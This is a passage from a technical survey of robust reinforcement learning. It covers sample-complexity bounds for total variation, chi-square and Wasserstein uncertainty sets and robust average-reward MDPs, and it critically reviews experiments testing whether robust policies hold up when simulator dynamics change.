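Ramani also bounds the loss when the noise in deployment has a different distribution from the sampled noise. The bound has a term that depends on the radius and vanishes as the data grow, plus a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions, which more data doesn't reduce. In the example with $\gamma=0.9$, the bound multiplies that distance by 2,000, so it exceeds the maximum return of 10 once the distance passes 0.005. The bound also gets worse as the radius grows, so it can't be used to show that a larger radius helps. The coverage guarantee is stronger and still applies if the set contains the deployment distribution.

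Most research on learning robust policies assumes this second purpose. The radius is treated as fixed and known, and the question is how many samples from the nominal system the planner needs to find a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

### When the planner can sample any state and action

In the simplest case, the planner has a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a next state for any requested state and action. The planner estimates each nominal distribution from $n$ samples, puts the uncertainty set around the estimate, and runs robust value iteration.

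For total variation sets, as Lu and colleagues report, Shi and colleagues (2023) proved upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithms. With $A$ actions per state, the total number of samples is on the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac1{1-\gamma},\frac1\rho\Big\}\cdot\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

In an ordinary MDP the first factor is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so by this measure the robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$ it needs about a tenth as many. Apart from logarithms, the number of samples per state-action pair doesn't grow with the number of states, so finding a good policy for a known radius takes far less data than certifying a set that covers estimation error.

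The saving arises because total variation uncertainty compresses the range of robust values. Let $B$ be the difference between the highest and lowest value. Sampling error in one worst-case step is about the standard deviation of the next-state value divided by $\sqrt n$. These errors add up over the horizon, but the standard deviation can't be large at every step, and the accumulated error is at most on the order of

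$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac Bn}.$$

$B$ is always at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ and, with a total variation set, also at most about $1/\rho$, as shown earlier. Setting the error equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the bound on the number of samples.

This advantage depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms. Suppose we instead allow an error of 1% of the range of values. With $\gamma=0.99$, the ordinary problem has a range of up to 100 and needs on the order of $10^6$ samples per pair. The robust problem has a range of about 10, so the allowed error is ten times smaller, and it needs on the order of $10^7$ samples per pair.

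For chi-square sets, Shi and colleagues found that the robust problem can need many more samples than the ordinary one. At a radius of 1, it needs on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples, about 100 times as many as the ordinary problem when $\gamma=0.99$. For very large radii, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the radius.

The difficulty comes from rare events. If an action leads to disaster with nominal probability $b$, the worst-case probability in a chi-square set of radius 1 is $b+\sqrt{b(1-b)}$. This is 0.0101 for $b=0.0001$ and 0.0204 for $b=0.0004$, so an estimation error of 0.0003 changes the worst case by 0.0103, enough to matter over a horizon of 100 steps. A total variation set adds $\rho$ to either probability, so the error stays at 0.0003. At $b=0.0001$, a sample of 1,000 transitions has a 90% chance of containing no disasters, in which case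 the chi-square planner treats disaster as impossible.

Clavier and co-workers (2024) extended the total variation analysis to general $L_p$ norms, and Li, Wang and Si (2026) obtained near-optimal bounds for s-rectangular sets based on divergences. For the total variation set, the bounds can be improved only by logarithmic factors.

### When the planner can only interact

A planner that learns by running episodes from a fixed starting state cannot request data about a state of its choice. Lu and colleagues proved that this can make robust learning impossible, no matter how many episodes the planner runs.

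Their example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives 0. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. Under the nominal kernel, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability 0.9, say, and the other with probability 0.3, but the learner isn't told which is which. The uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius 0.1.

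Every training episode stays in the good state, so the learner never sees what the actions do in the bad one. Nature moves the process to the bad state with probability 0.1 on the first transition, where the learner must choose an action. The robust value is 2.79 with the right action and 2.73 with the wrong one. Since the learner can only guess, its expected loss is at least 0.03 per episode in one of the two possible versions of the problem. By linking copies of this example, Lu and colleagues showed that the loss can be on the order of $\rho H$ per episode for a horizon of $H$ steps. With a generative model, a few dozen samples from the bad state would almost certainly be enough to identify the right action.

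The same difficulty affects R-contamination, because the total variation and R-contamination sets coincide when transitions are deterministic. Running ordinary reinforcement learning with a smaller discount factor doesn't help, because the equivalence requires a policy that is optimal from every state. A learner that starts in the good state and never leaves it doesn't have the data to find such a policy.

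Assuming that every transition has positive probability (full support) is not enough either. If the good state led to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$, a learner with $H=30$ would need about a billion transitions from the good state to see the bad one once. A 2022 paper by Dong et al. claimed to give an efficient algorithm under this assumption, but Lu et al. found an error in its proof.

Their vanishing-minimal-value assumption, that the optimal robust value is zero in some state, removes the obstacle. Since rewards are non-negative, every policy earns zero there in the worst case. Nature sends all the probability it moves to that state, where the learner's actions make no difference. The process avoids being moved there with probability $1-\rho$ per step, and nature can then make a next state at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as under the nominal kernel. The two factors cancel,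 so rewards collected in any state contribute no more often than the nominal process visits it. States that training rarely reaches therefore have little effect on the robust value.

That state need not be a fail state. Suppose an episode has two steps, and state 1 has reward 0 and leads with probability $\rho$ to state 2, which has reward 1. Nature can remove exactly that probability, so state 1 has robust value zero even though the nominal process can leave it.

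The assumption has to be true of the actual system. If we add an artificial fail state to the hard example, nature uses it instead of the bad state, and the robust value is $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$ whatever the learner would do in the bad state. The learner can therefore solve the modified problem without learning which action to take in the bad state.

Under the assumption, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues works as follows.

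1. Estimate the nominal kernel from all transitions so far.
2. Compute robust values backwards from the end of the episode, adding a bonus for state-action pairs with few observations. Cap the results at $\min\{H,1/\rho\}$.
3. Run one episode with the actions that have the highest optimistic values, add its transitions to the data, and repeat.

The algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after on the order of $\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. At $\rho=0$ this matches the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. In the inventory problem, $SA$ becomes the maximum order size times the sum of the stock capacity and the largest allowed backlog.

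### Average reward instead of discounted reward

For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a queue of jobs on a server, the planner may care about the average reward per step. The robust Bellman equation then has two unknowns:

$$g+h(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $g$ is the optimal robust average reward, and $h(s)$ measures how good it is to start in $s$ compared with other states. The span of $h$ is the difference between its highest and lowest values.

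When the contamination radius $R$ is constant, the problem again reduces to an ordinary discounted one. If $U$ is the optimal value function of the ordinary problem with discount factor $1-R$, substituting the contamination formula shows that $h=U$ and $g=R\min_xU(x)$ solve the equation. In the three-state example with $p=0.6$ and $R=0.1$, the minimum of $U$ is 2.56, so the robust average reward is 0.256, compared with 0.3 under the nominal kernel.

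The same substitution works for total variation if $U$ is defined with the mean of the worst $1-\rho$ share of outcomes. For rewards between 0 and 1, $U$ lies between 0 and $1/\rho$, so the span is at most $1/\rho$. Neither argument requires the nominal process to mix, meaning that the effect of its starting state fades over time.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved more broadly that any positive total variation or Wasserstein radius guarantees a solution with the same $g$ for every starting state, even for s-rectangular sets and rewards that depend on the next state. For a Wasserstein set of order 1, the span is at most $c/\rho$, where $c$ is the largest distance between two states. From any state, nature can reach the worst state with probability at least $\rho/c$ per step, so the advantage of a good starting state can't last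 long.

Learning from samples is harder, because without discounting the Bellman operator doesn't shrink the largest gap between two value functions. The worst-case step also remains biased for total variation and Wasserstein sets. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use one next state per estimate for contamination and a multilevel Monte Carlo method for the other two sets:

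1. Draw a level $k$, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on, up to a cap $K$.
2. Draw $2^{k+1}$ next states and compute the worst case from all of them. Subtract the average of the worst cases computed from each half.
3. Divide this correction by the probability of drawing level $k$, and add it to the worst case computed from the first next state alone.

On average, the correction at level $k$ equals the change in the expected estimate when the sample doubles from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}$. These changes add up, so the final estimate has the same bias as one computed from $2^{K+1}$ next states. With $K=10$, the method has the same bias as using 2,048 next states but draws only 12 on average. The drawback is higher variance, because the rare high levels get large weights.

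To prove convergence, Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal measure gaps by their span and assume that, under every kernel in the set, the process can reach all states and has no fixed period. The three-state example violates this assumption because its nominal process returns to the start exactly every two steps. Even when the assumption holds, the span may not shrink at every update. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. Averaging the values 0.5, 1 and 0 over next states gives 1, 0 and 0.75, so the span is still 1. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) constructs a measure of the gap that does shrink, under further assumptions.

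Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, and Lu, Chen and Si instead estimate the nominal kernel and solve a robust discounted problem with $\gamma$ close to 1. In the table, $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, $\kappa$ is the factor by which each update shrinks the gap, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability, and $H_0$ and $H_\rho$ are the spans for the ordinary and robust problems.

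| Result | Sets | Samples, up to logarithms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, evaluating one policy | All three | $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}^2/((1-\kappa)^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Process mixes under every kernel in the set |
| Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, Q-learning | All three | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ times a problem-dependent constant | Nominal process mixes under changing policies; limited radius |
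| Yang and colleagues, optimal policy | Total variation | $SA\,(\min\{H_0,H_\rho\}+\rho H_\rho^2)/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$ | One recurring group of states under every policy and kernel |
| Lu, Chen and Si, optimal policy | Total variation and Wasserstein | $SA\,H_\rho^2/(p_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Any positive radius |

Yang and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so their rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Robustness can lower the optimal average reward by at most $\rho H_0$. If the planner tolerates a larger error, the term $\rho H_\rho^2$ disappears, and solving the ordinary problem is good enough. For example, with $H_0=20$ and $\rho=0.001$, the loss is at most 0.02, so a planner who accepts an error of 0.05 can largely ignore the uncertainty.

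If the radius is the same at every state-action pair, $H_\rho$ is at most $1/\rho$, and the number of samples needed is at most on the order of $SA/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$. This agrees with the discounted bound of Shi and colleagues, since an error of $\varepsilon$ per step corresponds to a discounted error of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Yang and colleagues also allow smaller radii at some state-action pairs, and $H_\rho$ can then be much larger than $1/\rho$.

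The bound of Lu, Chen and Si needs the weakest assumption but contains the factor $1/p_{\min}^2$, which is 10,000 if the rarest transition has probability 0.01. In their experiments on a three-state problem, with $n$ ranging from 10 to 100,000 samples per state-action pair, the error in the estimated average reward fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ for all the sets they tested. Their results for Kullback–Leibler sets are much weaker. The radius has to stay below about $p_{\min}$, so that no transition's probability can be reduced to zero. In the nominal system, any state that can be revisited indefinitely under some policy must also be reachable, under some policy, from every other such state. Even under these conditions, the span can grow exponentially with the number of states.

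## Do robust policies hold up when the dynamics change?

To test a robust method, researchers usually train a policy in a nominal simulator, change the simulator, and measure the policy's return without further training. They repeat this for changes of different sizes and plot the return against the size of the change, using an ordinary policy trained in the same nominal simulator as the baseline. If the method works, the robust policy has a slightly lower return than the ordinary one when nothing changes and a higher return when the change is large.

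### What the usual test can show

The change in dynamics is usually either a random disturbance or a new value for a physical parameter, such as the mass of a pole. Whether the uncertainty set contains the changed dynamics depends on the kind of change. If a random action replaces the chosen one with probability $\varepsilon$, the next state still follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so every R-contamination set with $R\ge\varepsilon$ contains the disturbed kernel.

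Changing a physical parameter in a deterministic simulator, by contrast, shifts the next state. A heavier pole, for example, ends each step at a slightly different angle. As with the robot that stops slightly further than predicted, a Wasserstein set can cover this shift, but no contamination or total variation set with a radius below 1 can. So if a policy from robust fitted Q-iteration still makes a simulated walker walk well in a deterministic simulator after a joint becomes stiffer, its total variation guarantee doesn't explain why.

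The test also covers few kernels. Changing one parameter alters the transitions in all states together, whereas a rectangular set allows the worst distribution to be chosen separately for each state. Even if every tested kernel lies in the set, the lowest point on the curve is only an upper bound on the robust value. On a small grid, robust policy evaluation would give the exact worst case, but experimenters rarely report it.

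### Contamination gains from a shorter horizon

In 2021, Wang and Zou trained policies in a disturbed environment and tested them in the clean one, the reverse of the usual order. The tasks were crossing a 4×4 frozen lake without falling into a hole, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a taxi. During training, each transition led to a uniformly random state with probability $p$. Over 30 runs, robust Q-learning earned much more reward in the clean environment than ordinary Q-learning, and its advantage grew as $p$ and $R$ increased. Wang and Zou plotted these results but did not tabulate the scores.

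However, the uncertainty set excludes the clean lake for every $R$ below 1, so the robust value is not a guarantee of performance there. In the training environment, each of the 16 cells has probability at least $p/16$ of being the next state, and every kernel in the R-contamination set keeps at least a fraction $1-R$ of that probability. On the clean lake, most cells have probability zero because they cannot be reached in one step.

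A shorter horizon better explains the gain. Rewards on the lake are never negative and a hole acts as a fail state, so if the table of values starts at zero, robust Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. With the $\gamma=0.96$ used on the lake and $R=0.2$, for example, that discount factor is 0.768. An ordinary learner with the same discount factor would also make any gain that the robust learner makes on the lake.

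The smaller discount factor may help because it passes less noise from one state to another. The step size on the lake was 0.8, so each table entry consisted mostly of its latest sample and was therefore noisy.

Wang and Zou did not compare their method with ordinary Q-learning at a lower discount factor, and neither did *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which later retested contamination. The racing-car experiment of Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two explanations either, because its robust method was to lower the discount factor.

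Wang and Zou also compared robust Q-learning with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains the agent and an adversary in turn. In their version, the adversary picks the next state with probability $R$. They tested both methods on the taxi task, in an environment that sent the taxi to the state with the lowest learned value with probability $p$. This environment is close to a true worst case and lies in the uncertainty set if $p\le R$. Robust Q-learning obtained higher rewards and varied less between runs.

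This comparison favours robust Q-learning because nature's best choice under contamination is the same from every state. Robust Q-learning can read this choice directly from the table, while the adversary has to find it by trial and error. The result is weak evidence about adversarial training in problems with no formula for nature's best choice, such as those where the adversary pushes a robot.

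### Random neighbours do as well as the worst ones

*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed the usual order of training in the clean environment and then adding disturbances. It trained five agents per method and tested each one 100 times. In one task, the agent had to walk across a grid with a cliff along one side, and random actions sometimes replaced the ones it chose.

The ordinary agent learned the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge. Agents trained against the worst neighbouring state learned a safer route further from the edge, but the contamination agent did not. This agrees with the theory, because under contamination nature can send the agent over the cliff from any cell.

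The same pattern appeared with neural networks on small control tasks and on three simulated walking and running robots. The contamination learners performed poorly under random actions and changed parameters. The neighbour method got more reward than the others in some, but not all, of the disturbed tests.

The paper attributes the failure of R-contamination to implausible transitions in its uncertainty set, but the learners' estimate of the minimum may also be responsible. The learners stored the action values computed during training and used the lowest as the minimum value over all states. One bad network output could therefore distort every later update. An ordinary deep Q-network with discount factor $0.99(1-R)$ would not have needed this estimate.

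Another experiment in the paper makes it doubtful that the neighbour method's gains come from planning for the worst case. Replacing the pessimistic agent, which searches for bad neighbouring states, with one that picks a neighbouring state at random produced a policy that performed about as well.

With random neighbours, the learner's target gives weight $1-R$ to the value of the nominal next state and weight $R$ to the value of a random neighbour. This is close to ordinary training in a simulator that sometimes executes a random action, and many of the tests use the same disturbance. Adding noise to the actions during training might therefore have worked as well as the robust method.

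### Total variation and Wasserstein planners on a frozen lake

More recently, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) compared total variation, chi-square and Wasserstein sets in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many sequences of actions from the current state, to use the worst case over an uncertainty set instead of the average over next states. They used a radius of 0.5 for all three sets, although equal radii do not allow comparable changes in the dynamics.

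On the frozen lake, the slip probability is the chance that a random move replaces the chosen one. The planner assumes a slip probability that may differ from the actual one. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings over 100 runs, with 4,000 simulated sequences per plan.

| Assumed slip | Actual slip | Ordinary | Total variation | Chi-square | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
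| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 71 | 71 | 62 | 72 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 34 | 39 | 33 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 65 | 68 | 95 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 41 | 42 | 65 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 21 | 24 | 35 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 15 | 18 | 55 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 20 |

The Wasserstein and chi-square planners look far more robust than the ordinary one when the assumed slip is 0.1 or 0.3, but they also do much better when the assumed slip is correct. Dam and colleagues suggest that robust planning may encourage more reliable decisions even without a mismatch. That can't fully explain the advantage, because an exact ordinary planner with the correct model is already optimal for the actual lake.

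The ordinary search must therefore be far from optimal. With an actual slip probability of 0.3, it succeeded 10% of the time when it assumed the correct probability and 71% of the time when it wrongly assumed no slip. For every actual slip probability tested, the best result came from a planner that assumed no slip. Most of the robust planners' advantage seems to come from compensating for poor search in a noisy model rather than from protecting against a wrong model.

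The rows with an assumed slip of zero also indicate how much the results vary by chance. Each action then has one possible outcome, so the chi-square set contains only the nominal kernel. The chi-square planner should therefore behave exactly like the ordinary one, but their success rates differ by nine points at an actual slip of 0.3. With 100 runs, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a gap of this size is not surprising. The Wasserstein planner's 11-point lead at an actual slip of 0.5 is thus only weak evidence of a real advantage.

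The total variation radius of 0.5 covers every change in the table. Even raising the slip from 0 to 0.5 shifts only 0.375 of the probability, because a random move is sometimes the intended one. But at this radius no policy can guarantee a success rate above 1.6%, because crossing the lake takes at least six moves and nature can send the player into a hole with probability 0.5 on each.

### Changed bodies and a physical robot

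In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) trained policies on six simulated continuous control tasks and then changed the bodies and surfaces. They added a penalty to soft actor–critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The penalty measures how sensitive the expected next-state value is to the parameters of a local model of the next state. Shifting that model's mean moves all next states by the same small distance, which a Wasserstein set would also allow. In their main version, the uncertainty set is larger in the directions that affect the value most.

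They trained each method with five random seeds and tested it at 20 values of each physical parameter, with 100 episodes per value. The score is the 10th percentile of the return, averaged over the parameter's range, and the maximum is 1,000. The table shows the results for a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk. The L1 and L2 penalties apply to the weights of the value network. They are a common way to reduce overfitting and don't involve an uncertainty set.

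| Changed parameter | No penalty | L1 weight penalty | L2 weight penalty | Value-sensitive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin length | 493 | 407 | 503 | 572 |
| Torso density | 471 | 601 | 526 | 602 |
| Joint damping | 676 | 712 | 795 | 785 |
| Ground friction | 684 | 907 | 770 | 970 |
| All four at once | 523 | 524 | 526 | 535 |

Across all six tasks, the robust method outscored the unpenalised one in 20 of the 24 comparisons where a single parameter changed. But a plain weight penalty achieved much of the gain for the walking robot, and the gain was only about 2% when all four parameters changed together. The L1 weight penalty did best when a parameter drifted at random during the episode instead of staying at a new value.

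Zhang, Wang and Boedecker also trained policies in simulation for a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, and ran 50 trials with each method. The robot failed to stand up with the ordinary policy, but with the robust policy it stood as well as it had in simulation. In the walking task, the ordinary policy hardly moved the robot's legs, while the robust policy moved all of them but did much worse than in simulation.

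They compared these results with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, such as the robot's mass (from 10 to 14 kg) and its motor strength (by 20% in either direction). Domain randomisation learned more slowly in simulation. On the physical robot, the robust method was good enough to replace domain randomisation for standing but was still worse for walking.

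Sensor delay may be part of the reason. The simulator had none by default, but the physical robot's sensors could lag by up to 40 milliseconds, longer than the 30 milliseconds between commands. Robust MDPs assume that the policy sees the current state, so an uncertainty set does not cover this delay. Domain randomisation can vary the delay during training.

Domain randomisation depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the simulator's parameters. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker found that varying one setting of the motor controller too widely prevented learning even in simulation, while varying it too little produced policies that failed on the robot. It also needs a simulator whose parameters the user can change. Because domain randomisation maximises average return over the sampled simulators, it gives no worst-case guarantee even within the chosen ranges.

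### The price when nothing changes

Robust policies can earn less reward than ordinary ones when the simulator is accurate. In the experiments of *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary methods could do better than the neighbour method in the unchanged environment. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker largely avoided this loss by increasing the radius only until performance in the nominal simulator dropped. This rule is practical when the size of the change in dynamics is unknown, but the resulting radius is unrelated to that size.

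Dam and colleagues measured the effect of the radius in a betting game. The player starts with 5 units, stakes any whole number of them on each bet, and wins by reaching 10. They gave the planners a win probability of 0.6 for each bet and used Wasserstein radii from 0.1 to 0.9. Planners with radii of 0.1 and 0.3 did better when the actual probability was 0.6 or more. Larger radii gave steadier results and did better when the actual probability was below 0.6, and a radius of 0.5 was a compromise.

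They attribute the robust planners' advantage in this game to smaller bets, but this is hard to reconcile with the odds. Staking all 5 units at once wins the game with the same probability as a single bet. Betting one unit at a time wins 88% of games if each bet wins with probability 0.6, but only 12% if that probability is 0.4. An exact ordinary planner would therefore choose small bets for the assumed odds, and small bets are the wrong choice if the odds turn out to be unfavourable. If the player knew only that the probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, the robust policy would stake everything on the first bet, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of winning.
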